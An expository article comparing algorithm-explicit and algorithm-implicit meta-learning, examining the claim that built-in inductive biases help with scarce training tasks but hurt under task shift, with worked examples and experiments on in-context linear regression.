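# Algorithm-explicit and algorithm-implicit meta-learning: built-in assumptions, scarce training tasks and failure on different tasks

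## What the two kinds of meta-learning are and what is claimed about them

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many learning problems so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. An ordinary image classifier trains on thousands of labelled photographs to recognise a fixed list of things. A meta-learner trains on thousands of small classification problems, each with its own list, and can then learn a new list. Meta-learning is most useful where labelled data are expensive or scarce. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues, 2023) mentions medicine, robotics and the translation of rare languages.

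Meta-learners differ in where their learning procedure comes from. In algorithm-explicit methods, a person specifies the procedure. In algorithm-implicit methods, a neural network takes in examples and outputs predictions, using a procedure it acquired through training. Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026) introduced these names in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*. They claimed that the strong assumptions built into explicit methods help when training tasks are scarce and hurt when new tasks differ from the training tasks. The first half of this claim agrees with learning theory. The second half has weaker support, and a good deal of experimental evidence suggests the opposite.

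### Tasks, shots and bias

In meta-learning, a task is one learning problem. Woerner and colleagues define it by its possible inputs, its possible labels, the distribution from which input-label pairs are drawn, and a loss function that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. Telling lions from school buses in photographs is a task, and so is sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. For each task, the learner receives a support set of labelled examples to learn from and must then predict the labels of a query set. "Shots" are the labelled examples per class, and "ways" are the classes. A five-way one-shot image task therefore has five labelled images, and a random guess has a one-in-five chance of labelling a query correctly.

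Meta-training takes the learner through many such tasks and adjusts its weights to improve its performance on the query sets. Meta-testing then measures how well it learns tasks that were left out of meta-training. Researchers can draw many tasks from one dataset. A common benchmark, miniImageNet, has 100 classes of small colour photographs, with 600 images in each. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 64 of the classes for meta-training, 16 for checking progress and 20 for meta-testing. To make a task, a program draws five classes at random, takes one or a few images from each as the support set, and takes some of their remaining images as queries.

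Sixty-four classes yield about 7.6 million different groups of five, but that count overstates the benchmark's variety because every task recombines the same 64 kinds of object. "Few training tasks" can mean few draws or little variety among the draws, and a learner may face one shortage without the other.

Meta-training aims at a low meta-risk. Write A for a learning procedure and A(S) for the predictor that it makes out of a support set S. Then

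meta-risk of A = average, over tasks T and over support sets S from T, of the expected loss of A(S) on new inputs from T.

The meta-risk is an average over a particular distribution of tasks, so a procedure can have a very low meta-risk and still perform very badly on tasks that this distribution rarely or never produces.

Infinitely many rules fit any five images, so the images alone cannot determine a classifier. Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026), in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an old example from philosophy. Someone points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", which might mean rabbit, rabbit's ear or rabbit's whisker. People mostly choose the whole animal because they already lean towards whole objects when learning words. This leaning is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others that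 fit the same data equally well. An inductive bias is called built-in if the designer fixes it and learned if the learner picks it up from the meta-training tasks. Nearly every meta-learner has some of each.

### One task through three learners

The three meta-learners described below each receive five labelled photographs, showing a lion, a school bus, a vase, a violin and a mushroom, and an unlabelled photograph of another lion.

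A prototypical network, the method of Snell and colleagues, passes each image through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, which is to say a point in an embedding space. It then averages the points belonging to each class and calls the average the prototype of that class:

prototype of class k = (sum of the points of the support images in class k) / (number of those images)

With one shot there is nothing to average, and the prototype is just the point of the single image. The query image goes through the same network. The classifier measures the squared distance d from the query's point to each of the five prototypes and converts the distances into probabilities:

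p(class k) = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ)

If the distances to the lion, mushroom, vase, violin and bus were 1, 4, 5, 9 and 9, "lion" would get a probability of about 94%.

In this method, meta-training adjusts only the embedding network. Snell and colleagues chose the rest of the calculation themselves, reasoning that a classifier with so little data should have a very simple bias. The calculation assumes that each class forms a single round cluster in the embedding space. It can draw only flat boundaries between classes in that space, because with squared distances it is equivalent to a linear classifier. On miniImageNet, the method classified 49.4% of five-way queries correctly with one shot and 68.2% with five. A plain nearest-neighbour rule, using features from an ordinary classifier trained on the same 64 classes, got 28.9% and 49.8%. With one shot, both methods give each query the class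 of its nearest example, so much of the one-shot gap must come from the embedding and the way of measuring distance.

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, goes about it differently. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, start with a neural network that has five outputs, one per class, and with weights θ. The network makes its predictions for the five support images, and the loss L records how bad they are. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, shows how each weight affects it. MAML then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

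θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ, S)

Here α is the step size and S is the support set. The network with the new weights θ′ classifies the sixth photograph. MAML often takes several such steps.

So far this is ordinary training on five images, which from random starting weights would come to nothing. The difference lies in θ. During meta-training MAML adapts to each of a batch of tasks in the way just described, measures the loss of each adapted network on that task's query images Q, and corrects the starting weights so that the adapted networks would have done better:

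θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′, Q)

The sum runs over the tasks in the batch, β is a second step size, and the gradient is with respect to θ. The method computes the loss with the adapted weights but updates the starting weights, so it must take a gradient through a gradient. Finn and colleagues say the method trains a model "to be easy to fine-tune".

Tenenbaum and McCoy note that conventional networks often need hundreds or thousands of training steps to learn functions that a MAML network learns in a few steps or even one. The two networks differ only in their starting weights, so the learned bias that makes fast learning possible must be in those weights, while the learning procedure itself is hand-written.

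The third learner is a transformer, a neural network in which every input item can draw on every other item through an operation called attention. It receives the task as a sequence of six items. Each of the first five joins the code of an image to the code of its label, and the sixth joins the code of the query image to a marker meaning "label unknown". The network processes the sequence once and outputs a label. The program contains no class average, distance to a prototype or gradient step on the support set. The weights stay the same between tasks and only the input changes, so this is in-context learning. Large language models do something similar when they continue a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

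During meta-training, gradient descent adjusts the transformer's weights until the query predictions are good across many tasks. But it plays no part when the finished transformer learns about lions and vases. The transformer's makers would have to study it to find out what it does with the five examples.

### Who wrote the procedure

Woerner and colleagues base their definitions on two kinds of function. A learning algorithm A takes a support set S and returns a predictor, A(S) = f. The other function, g, which they call demonstration-conditioned inference, takes a support set S and a query x and returns a prediction directly, g(S, x) = ŷ.

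A learning system is algorithm-explicit if it is characterised by an explicit procedure A that maps the support set to a predictor. The examples given are a network under gradient descent, the nearest-neighbour rule and MAML, and a prototype classifier is also counted as explicit in the experiments. A system is algorithm-implicit if it works through a function g with trained parameters, and nobody specifies the learning algorithm, which "emerges from the learned parameters". The examples given are in-context learning and three attention-based meta-learners, SNAIL, CAML and GPICL.

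The two kinds of meta-learning can compute the same things, because each description can always be rewritten as the other. For a fixed support set, any deterministic g is a function from queries to predictions, which is a predictor. So g turns each support set into a predictor, and that makes it a learning algorithm. Conversely, given a learning algorithm A, we can define g(S, x) as the prediction that A(S) makes for x. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) also cites a proof that MAML is as expressive as black-box learners.

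Whether a meta-learner is algorithm-explicit or algorithm-implicit depends on whether a person specified its learning rule. If meta-training happened to leave a transformer computing exactly the nearest-prototype rule, its predictions would match those of a prototypical network on every task, but it would still be algorithm-implicit because no person had specified the rule. We therefore can't predict from the label alone how a learner will behave with few training tasks or on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Any such prediction has to rest on the biases that tend to accompany the label.

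Woerner and colleagues do link being implicit with having few built-in assumptions, describing implicit algorithms as black boxes "with minimal inductive biases". They say that any bias in these algorithms comes from the computational structure of g, but that structure can contain more bias than "minimal" suggests. Some black-box learners in the review by Vettoruzzo and colleagues pass each support example through a network, average the results into a single code for the task, and use that code to guide the predictions. Nobody has written down a learning procedure, but the averaging guarantees that the order of the examples makes no difference. This symmetry is a rather strong built-in bias. TAIL, the transformer that Woerner and colleagues built, has the same symmetry by design.

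### The cases in between

Methods also differ in how much of the learning algorithm the designer specifies and how much is learned in meta-training. *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes meta-learning in general as learning the inductive bias of a learning algorithm, and lists the starting weights, the optimiser, the loss function and the architecture as things that different methods have learned. Each of these that is learned in meta-training instead of being set by the designer makes a method somewhat less explicit and more implicit.

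| Learner | What a person fixes | What meta-training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifier on a ready-made embedding | Averages, distances, choice of the nearest prototype | Nothing |
| Prototypical network | The same | The embedding |
| MAML | Gradient descent on the support loss | The starting weights, sometimes the step sizes |
| Learned optimiser | A predictor whose weights change step by step | The rule for each step |
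| Network that averages codes of the examples | The average | The codes and the use made of them |
| Transformer on the whole support set | The architecture and the input format | The route from examples to prediction |

Learned optimisers sit near the middle. One version that Vettoruzzo and colleagues describe keeps MAML's formula but puts a trained network h where the gradient stood:

θ′ = θ − α h(θ, S, ∇L)

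The designer has still decided that learning means changing a predictor's weights in steps, with the gradient available at each step. How the gradient is used depends on h, whose output could in principle be unaffected by it. The method is explicit if we classify it by the outline of the procedure and implicit if we classify it by what a step does, so it seems more useful to say which parts the designer fixed.

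Methods that combine hand-written parts are easier to classify. Proto-MAML, for instance, sets the last layer of a network from class prototypes and then runs gradient descent as MAML does. It is still algorithm-explicit because a person specified both stages.

### Two clashes of wording

The words "explicit" and "implicit" already had other uses in this literature, and two of them are close enough to mislead.

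Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, sort learners by what they amortise, meaning which computation they learn once and reuse across tasks. Their example is the motion of objects on different planets, where Newton's laws always hold and only the strength of gravity has to be worked out for each planet. Every learner in their scheme has a summary step, which turns the task's data into a representation, and a prediction step, which combines that representation with the query. In parametric amortisation, the summary step is learned and the prediction step has a fixed form, as with learned optimisers. In implicit amortisation, the prediction step is learned and the summary step only passes on the data or a sample of them. In explicit amortisation, both steps are learned.

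In-context learning is therefore implicit in both vocabularies, but the two classify some other methods differently. A neural process, which Mittal and colleagues give as an example of explicit amortisation, learns both the code for a dataset and the way to predict from it. This places it towards the algorithm-implicit end of the scale used by Woerner and colleagues. MAML, a standard example of an algorithm-explicit method, falls outside Mittal's explicit class because it trains no separate prediction step. Mittal and colleagues add that their division is partly a matter of convention, because anything the summary step computes could move into the prediction step. The reverse does not hold, since the summary step has no access to the query.

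The other clash is in a name. Rajeswaran and colleagues called their variant of MAML "implicit MAML", or iMAML. In place of a few gradient steps, it looks for the weights φ that minimise

L(φ, S) + (λ/2) ‖φ − θ‖²

The first term rewards a good fit to the support set and the second penalises distance from the starting weights θ. "Implicit" refers to implicit differentiation, which computes the gradient for meta-training from the solution of this problem alone. This saves memory because the steps that led to the solution don't have to be stored. iMAML is algorithm-explicit because the formula specifies what the learner does with a support set.

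The same formula contains both learned and built-in bias. Meta-training supplies θ, and the designer usually sets λ, which determines how much weight θ gets relative to the evidence from the new task. The larger λ is, the closer the learner stays to what it learned from the training tasks and the less it adapts to the support set.

### The claim

Woerner and colleagues state the trade-off when defining the two kinds. They write that explicit methods "embed assumptions about the structure of optimal solutions". In their view, the strong inductive biases this creates are useful when there is little data for meta-training, but turn into "liabilities" once the target tasks are very unlike the training tasks. Implicit methods place no assumptions on the learning algorithm and can adapt to whatever structure a diverse collection of tasks contains, but they need more meta-training tasks to do so.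 The researchers also compare this with the history of deep learning, in which large datasets displaced hand-designed features.

The passage gives no derivation and cites no experiment for either half of the claim. It also leaves the meaning of "liabilities" unclear. The word could mean that explicit learners lose more accuracy than implicit ones when moving from familiar to unfamiliar tasks, or only that they are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, perhaps because they were already less accurate on familiar ones. An experiment can support one reading and refute the other, so the drop in accuracy and the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks need separate attention.

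Vettoruzzo and colleagues give a different picture in their review, which rates three families of meta-learner on a list of criteria. For needing few training tasks, distance-based learners get a tick, while black-box learners and optimisation-based ones such as MAML get a cross. This only partly agrees with the scarcity claim, because MAML is also explicit. For generalising to varied tasks outside the original distribution, only the optimisation-based family gets a tick, which is roughly the opposite of what Woerner and colleagues propose. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show that the claim was far from common knowledge when it appeared.

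### Where the error comes from

We can separate the two halves of the claim by asking where a meta-learner's errors come from. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) sets out the standard answer for ordinary learning, which divides excess error into two parts. Approximation error is the gap between the best predictor in the restricted family the learner searches and the best predictor there is. The rest is estimation error, which arises because the learner has finitely many examples and doesn't find the best member of the family.

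Meta-learning has the same two parts one level up, with procedures in place of predictors and tasks in place of examples. Task shift adds another. Let M be the meta-risk on the distribution of training tasks and M′ the meta-risk on the distribution of target tasks. Let B be the best procedure of any kind for the training distribution, C the best one within the class that the designer allows, and D the one that meta-training actually arrives at. Then

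M′(D) − M(B) = [M(C) − M(B)] + [M(D) − M(C)] + [M′(D) − M(D)]

The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the shift error. The equation holds without any assumptions because the intermediate terms cancel. The shift error can be negative if the target tasks are easy.

A wrong built-in bias causes approximation error. Suppose a class consists of red apples and green apples, and the embedding puts them in two separate clumps. The average of several support images then lands between the clumps, where there may be no apples. A prototype rule makes this mistake as long as the embedding keeps the clumps apart, so meta-training can help only by finding an embedding that brings them together.

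For the estimation error the classic treatment is that of Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a theory first published in 2000. Baxter represents a learner's bias as a hypothesis space, the set of predictors among which it may choose. A small space that contains a good predictor makes learning quick. A space without one makes it impossible, however much data arrives. A bias learner starts with a whole family of hypothesis spaces and uses n training tasks, with m examples of each, to select one of them. Baxter proves that, given enough examples per task, the following number of tasks is sufficient:

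n ≥ (256/ε²) log(8C/δ)

Here C is the capacity of the family, roughly the number of members that differ noticeably from one another. With probability at least 1 − δ, every space in the family will then have an average loss on new tasks that is at most ε higher than its loss on the training tasks.

The formula's figures are too large to take literally. For ε = 0.1 it gives more than 53,000 tasks even when the family has a single member, so there is nothing to select. The formula is useful for showing how the number of tasks scales. Halving ε quadruples it, and it also grows with the logarithm of the family's capacity. For neural networks that share a set of features across tasks, Baxter shows that the sufficient number of tasks grows roughly in proportion to the number of shared weights. A new task then needs only enough examples to fit a simple rule on top of the features.

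Baxter's family contains hypothesis spaces rather than procedures, but the same reasoning applies to procedures. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018) splits a meta-learner's error into terms, one of which reflects the complexity of the class of algorithms it can choose from. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (2020) attributes the gap between performance in meta-training and performance on new tasks to having too few tasks and too few examples within each task.

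This supports the part of the claim about scarce training tasks, with a qualification. A designer who fixes most of the procedure leaves a small class to choose from, so a few tasks are enough to choose well, while one who leaves nearly everything to a transformer needs many. But the number of tasks needed depends on the size of the class, and a hand-written procedure doesn't guarantee a small one. MAML, for example, learns every starting weight of its network, which may have as many weights as a transformer. Baxter also points out that some bias is always built in, because someone has to pick the family of hypothesis spaces, a choice Baxter calls the hyper-bias. The ideal family would contain just one small space with good solutions to every task in the environment, leaving no bias to learn.

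In an invented example, an explicit learner has an approximation error of 10 percentage points, and an estimation error of 2 points with few training tasks and 1 with many. An implicit learner has an approximation error of 1 point, and an estimation error of 20 points with few tasks and 2 with many. The explicit learner's total error is therefore lower with few tasks (12 points against 21) but higher with many (11 against 3). If the tasks then change, the implicit learner trained on many tasks still has the lower error as long as the change adds less than 8 points more to its error than to the explicit learner's. The approximation and estimation errors don't determine how much the change adds to each learner's error.

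Theorems about shift don't settle the matter either. Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, and only on average. If the average loss is 0.05, up to a quarter of the tasks may still have a loss of 0.2 or more. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) drops the assumption of a single environment, and its bound on the error includes a term for the divergence between the source tasks and the target tasks. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) similarly shows that in-context learners' risk on the target tasks is at most their risk on the training tasks plus a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions. But these are upper bounds, and an upper bound on how much shift can harm one learner doesn't show that another learner will be harmed less.

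The remedy Woerner and colleagues have in mind is more meta-training tasks, and one result bears on it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies reinforcement learning agents and bounds their error with one term for the mismatch between training and target environments and another that shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. Adding tasks may therefore fail to help if they have little to do with the target, and a larger collection protects against shift to the extent that it also covers a wider range of tasks.

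Both kinds of bias can fail when tasks change, but in different ways. A built-in bias may be wrong from the start, like the assumption that apples of two colours form a single clump. It then does harm on the training tasks too, where the designer may notice. It may instead suit the training tasks but not the target tasks, which is what Woerner and colleagues warn about. It may also suit both, as in Baxter's example of a preprocessing stage that removes small rotations and shifts from images of handwritten characters. This stage helps with every character, so it is just as useful for an unfamiliar alphabet, and no number of training tasks could have improved on it.

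A learned bias comes only from the training tasks. If every training task contains photographs of objects, an embedding may drop whatever doesn't help to tell objects apart, including the faint differences in texture that are needed to interpret a medical scan. A transformer may learn a way of using examples that works only for photographs. Explicit methods also run this risk, since a prototypical network learns its embedding and MAML learns its starting weights.

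Some explicit methods also have a fallback. MAML's gradient steps keep lowering the loss on the support set even when the starting weights suit the task badly. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe the resulting procedure as consistent, meaning that it arrives at the right answer given enough data from a task. A transformer's forward pass has no such guarantee. It is unclear how much the guarantee helps in a few-shot task with five labelled images, because it applies only when there is a lot of data.

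## Linear regression with a counted number of training tasks

It is hard to say how many training tasks a benchmark like miniImageNet really contains. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by training transformers on linear regression, where a task is a short list of numbers and a formula gives the best possible predictions. Their experiment is the cleanest measurement of how scarce training tasks affect an algorithm-implicit learner.

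Each task is a vector w of eight numbers. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and its label is

y = w·x + noise

Here w·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the noise has variance 0.25. The transformer receives up to 16 examples of one task and predicts each label from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew M task vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these M vectors, with fresh inputs and noise. For the test, they drew new vectors from the same distribution.

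This arrangement separates the number of tasks from the amount of data. A standard run had 500,000 training steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences. That is two million sequences per task with 64 tasks, and about 3,900 with 32,768 tasks.

### Two rules for comparison

Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two rules that they could write down exactly. One of them is the best possible rule for the M training tasks. It is a Bayesian estimator, which means that it starts from a probability for every possible task (the prior) and revises those probabilities as examples come in. Its prior gives each training task the probability 1/M and every other task zero, so "task-bound estimator" is a fair name for it. Let Eᵢ be the total squared error that training task i makes on the examples:

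Eᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²

The probability of task i and the resulting estimate of w are then

pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−Eₖ / 2σ²)

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The estimate is a weighted average of the training tasks, and those that fit the examples well get nearly all the weight.

The other rule is ridge regression, which is the best possible rule when tasks can come from anywhere in the normal distribution:

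ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs, y lists their labels, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits a linear function to the examples while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. iMAML's formula gives ridge regression for a linear predictor if the starting weights θ are fixed at zero, λ equals σ² and the loss is half the summed squared error. Ridge regression is algorithm-explicit and needs no training tasks.

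### Slopes of −1, 1 and 3

With one dimension instead of eight, a task is the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the training tasks have slopes −1 and +1, and a new task has slope 3. The new task's support set is one noiseless point, (1, 3), but both rules still assume a noise variance of 0.25.

The line with slope +1 misses the point by 2 and the line with slope −1 misses it by 4. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, and dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 8 and 32. The task-bound estimator therefore makes slope +1 about e²⁴, or 26 billion, times as probable as slope −1, and its estimate is 1 to many decimal places. More points at (1, 3) raise these odds further. The estimate always lies between −1 and +1 because it is an average of the two slopes.

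Ridge regression estimates the slope as 3 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4 after one point and 30 / (10 + 0.25) = 2.93 after ten. It shrinks the slope towards zero, but by less as examples accumulate, so it is consistent on linear tasks.

Let the target be the curve y = x², with the support points (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The products of input and label are 1 and −1, which cancel, so ridge regression gives a slope of 0. It therefore predicts 0 everywhere, even at the two support points, where the labels are 1. Repeating the points does not change this. A task-bound estimator whose training tasks were y = x² and y = −x² would favour the right curve by odds of almost nine million to one.

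The failure on the slope of 3 comes from a learned bias, since only the training tasks gave a reason to rule that slope out. The failure on the curve comes from the designer's built-in assumption that every answer is a line, and only this failure is of the kind that Woerner and colleagues warn about. A designer could fix it by giving ridge regression x² as an extra input, but would first have to suspect that the targets might curve.

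### From 64 tasks to 32,768

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the task-bound estimator. It was close to optimal on the tasks it had trained on and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more tasks, it began to differ from the task-bound estimator. It did better on new tasks and slightly worse than it could have done on the training tasks. This is the "non-Bayesian" behaviour of the title, because a transformer that fully minimised its training loss would match the task-bound estimator however many tasks there were.

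To find out where the change becomes decisive, Raventós and colleagues held the number of tasks fixed and enlarged the training batches to give the transformer two and four times as many sequences. The extra sequences fitted the transformer more closely to the training tasks up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵), and beyond it they brought the predictions closer to ridge regression. The threshold was in the same place when the researchers lengthened the training instead of enlarging the batches, and when they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

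The researchers also tested tasks between pairs of training tasks. At the midpoint, a transformer trained on 32 tasks did no better than the task-bound estimator. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the estimator but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression. The researchers then replaced each training task in the estimator's prior with a small cloud of similar tasks. Even with the best possible cloud width, the estimator did worse than the transformer on new tasks from 8,192 training tasks upwards, so a blurred memory of the training tasks doesn't explain the transformer's results.

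The threshold depends on both the learner and the problem. A smaller transformer, with four layers instead of eight and half the width, crossed it at about 3,000 tasks (2¹¹·⁵). Making this small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger model had no effect. The threshold fell consistently as the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, by a factor of a thousand. However, the small model was less accurate overall, and with strong weight decay the predictions stayed further from ridge regression even beyond the threshold.

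The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 16,000 tasks at 8 dimensions to 33,000 at 16 and 66,000 at 32. By contrast, the number of training tasks that the task-bound estimator needs grows exponentially with the dimension, because it can do well on a new task only if some training task lies close to it. At about a million tasks, the transformer was close to ridge regression in every dimension tested, while the task-bound estimator fell further behind as the dimension rose.

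*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorising to generalising as tasks become more diverse, in linear regression and in a ball-and-urn problem. For image tasks, a similar threshold is at about 8,192 tasks.

Raventós and colleagues didn't train an explicit meta-learner, but a simple case can be worked out. Suppose ridge regression shrinks its estimate towards a learned vector θ instead of towards zero. The best θ for a given set of training tasks is the average of their task vectors. The average of 64 random task vectors has an expected squared length of 8/64, or 0.125, against 8 for a single task. With 64 tasks, this learner would therefore already be almost the same as ordinary ridge regression, while the transformer was still tied to its training tasks. The learner has eight numbers to learn, and the transformer has more than a million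 weights. Baxter's theory predicts this advantage for a small class of procedures, though the designer has also supplied the knowledge that every task is linear.

### Why the transformer generalises at all

Training can lead to a different estimator even when the task-bound one has the lowest training loss. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain this by the order in which a learner learns the parts of its solution. They analysed kernel regression, which has fixed features and learns only how to weight them. Its predictions are sums of polynomials in its inputs, and it learns the low-degree polynomials before the high-degree ones.

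In the earliest phase, the learner predicts from the average training task alone. It then picks up a term of degree three,

constant × (Σⱼ yⱼ xⱼ)·x

which multiplies labels, inputs and the query x. With many examples this is close to ridge regression. Terms of degree five and above come last. They depend on finer statistics of the particular training tasks, such as their skewness, and they draw each estimate towards the nearest training task. Generalising is thus a halfway stage on the road to memorising.

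The slopes −1 and +1 show why the halfway stage works. Imagine a learner that sees one example at x = 1 and can only multiply its label by a constant c. On the two training slopes, with noise of variance 0.25, the average squared error of its estimate is

1.25c² − 2c + 1

which is smallest at c = 0.8. If the new task has slope 3 and gives the label 3, the learner's estimate is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. That is exactly the ridge answer, from a learner that has trained on nothing but −1 and +1. A more flexible learner could lower its training error further by pushing every estimate towards −1 or +1, and it would then get the slope of 3 wrong.

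On this account, the number of tasks matters only indirectly. A large random sample from a normal distribution has nearly the same statistics as the distribution itself, so the high-degree terms can pick up little difference between them. A small, well-chosen sample can have the same effect. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on four three-dimensional tasks, chosen so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in all directions. The network handled new tasks almost perfectly. It had still not memorised the four training tasks after a billion training sequences, although the theory implies that it eventually would.

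They then tested the idea on transformers, using sets of 256 tasks in eight dimensions. The sets had the same average and spread, and differed mainly in kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that reflects how heavy the tails are. Every transformer first approached ridge regression. With an ordinary random set of tasks, the transformer later began to memorise. When the researchers cut the kurtosis to 0.3 times its original value, memorising began later, and when they removed it, the transformer kept generalising until training ended. It did so with only 256 tasks, so generalising can't always require 16,384 or 32,768.

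Turnbull and Simon describe generalisation as underfitting, whereas Raventós and colleagues had argued that underfitting alone didn't explain their threshold, because it didn't move when they trained the small transformer four times as long. The two positions differ less than they seem to, since Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their training runs were finite, and memorising many thousands of tasks might take far longer than anyone has trained. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, found the same order of events in a model of documents on a limited number of topics. A predictor that adapts to new topics appeared early, and one specialised to the training topics appeared only once the training tokens outnumbered the parameters of the process that generated the data.

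Turnbull and Simon's network with fixed random features came close to ridge regression with about 64 training tasks, in nearly the same eight-dimensional problem that Raventós and colleagues used. Nobody wrote a learning procedure into that network, so it is as implicit as the transformer. It needs fewer tasks than the transformer because its features have a strong built-in bias towards simple polynomials. When training tasks are scarce, such a bias therefore seems to help whether or not a person has written the learning procedure.

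### More tasks or more data per task

Raventós and colleagues found that below the threshold, extra sequences from the same tasks made the transformer worse on new ones. A theorem from October 2026 points in a similar direction for a different kind of problem. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer-Based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models*, studied transformers that receive samples from an unfamiliar distribution, such as a set of sketches, and must generate more of the same kind. Training uses K tasks, J draws of a support set and query from each task, and N draws of random noise for each of those. Their upper bound on the error contains the sum

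1/√K + 1/√(KJ) + 1/√(KJN)

multiplied by a factor that grows only slowly with K, J and N. With K = 100, J = 100 and N = 1 the sum is 0.12. Collecting a hundred times as much data from each task lowers it only to 0.102, because the term 1/√K stays at 0.1. Four times as many tasks, with the original amount of data from each, would halve the sum to 0.06.

An upper bound can't prove that extra data per task is useless in practice, and this one assumes new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It also doesn't indicate that extra data could do harm, which happened in the regression experiment.

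The number of training tasks needed also depends on how many ways the tasks can vary. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) derived a bound in which the benefit of more training tasks depends on the intrinsic dimension of the task space (the number of independent ways tasks differ) and on the intrinsic dimension of the inputs. Training tasks cannot replace examples of the new task, however. According to *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026), more tasks make it easier to select a good procedure, but the procedure must still work out the new function from only the n examples in the prompt.

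### Tasks outside the training family

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so their experiment measures the effect of scarce training tasks but not of task shift. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied task shift using task vectors of length one in ten dimensions, which lie on the surface of a sphere. They trained transformers only on tasks from a cap of the sphere, which contains every vector within a chosen angle of a fixed pole, and tested them on tasks from the whole sphere.

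Transformers trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and poorly elsewhere. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere, including the region left out of training. The threshold was about 135 degrees with noisy labels, but it stayed near 120 degrees in as few as three dimensions and with two, three or ten layers. A Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the cap could not do this because, like the task-bound estimator, it never gives useful answers far outside its prior.

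The vectors missing from a 120-degree cap lie within 60 degrees of the opposite pole, and each is a training task with its sign reversed. If reversing the sign of every label always reversed the sign of a learner's prediction, a 90-degree cap would be enough to cover the whole sphere. Ridge regression has this symmetry built in, but the transformers had to learn something like it from a wider range of tasks.

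Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded only inside it, and with many tasks from a wide cap, they succeeded everywhere. When the prompt held only a few examples, the transformers specialised to a narrow cap were more accurate within it than ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the pull towards zero. The learned bias that made them fail outside the cap compensated for the missing examples.

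*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) gives an exact analysis of a simpler model, a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which is a simplified form of attention. The training tasks come from several subspaces, which are flat regions of the space of task vectors. In the simplest case, some training tasks depend only on inputs 1 to 5 of 20, and the others only on inputs 6 to 10. The paper proves that the transformer can solve tasks that mix the two groups, even though no training task does. Its error on these tasks falls to the variance of the noise as the prompts grow longer. The same is true for any task in the span of the training subspaces, which is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding and scaling vectors from those subspaces.

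Outside the span, the model fails by a definite amount. If the new tasks lie in a subspace tilted at an angle θ from the span, the error approaches

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span, and no lengthening of the prompt brings it lower. With q = 10 and no noise, a tilt of 30 degrees gives an error of 2.5. A tilt of 90 degrees gives 10, which is no better than predicting zero every time. The reason is that the model forms a rough estimate of w from the examples and multiplies it by a learned matrix. Training has taught that matrix to pass on the directions in which training tasks varied and to suppress the rest. In the example with 20 inputs, it would discard whatever the prompt revealed about inputs 11 to 20.

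Kwon and colleagues saw the same pattern in a GPT-2-style transformer, and again when the tasks were combinations of cosine curves or of certain polynomials. The result also agrees with *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025), which, according to Goddard and colleagues, found that transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to the training tasks. But span can't be the only condition for an ordinary transformer, because transformers trained on a cap of 15 degrees still failed on most of the sphere, even though that cap spans all ten dimensions.

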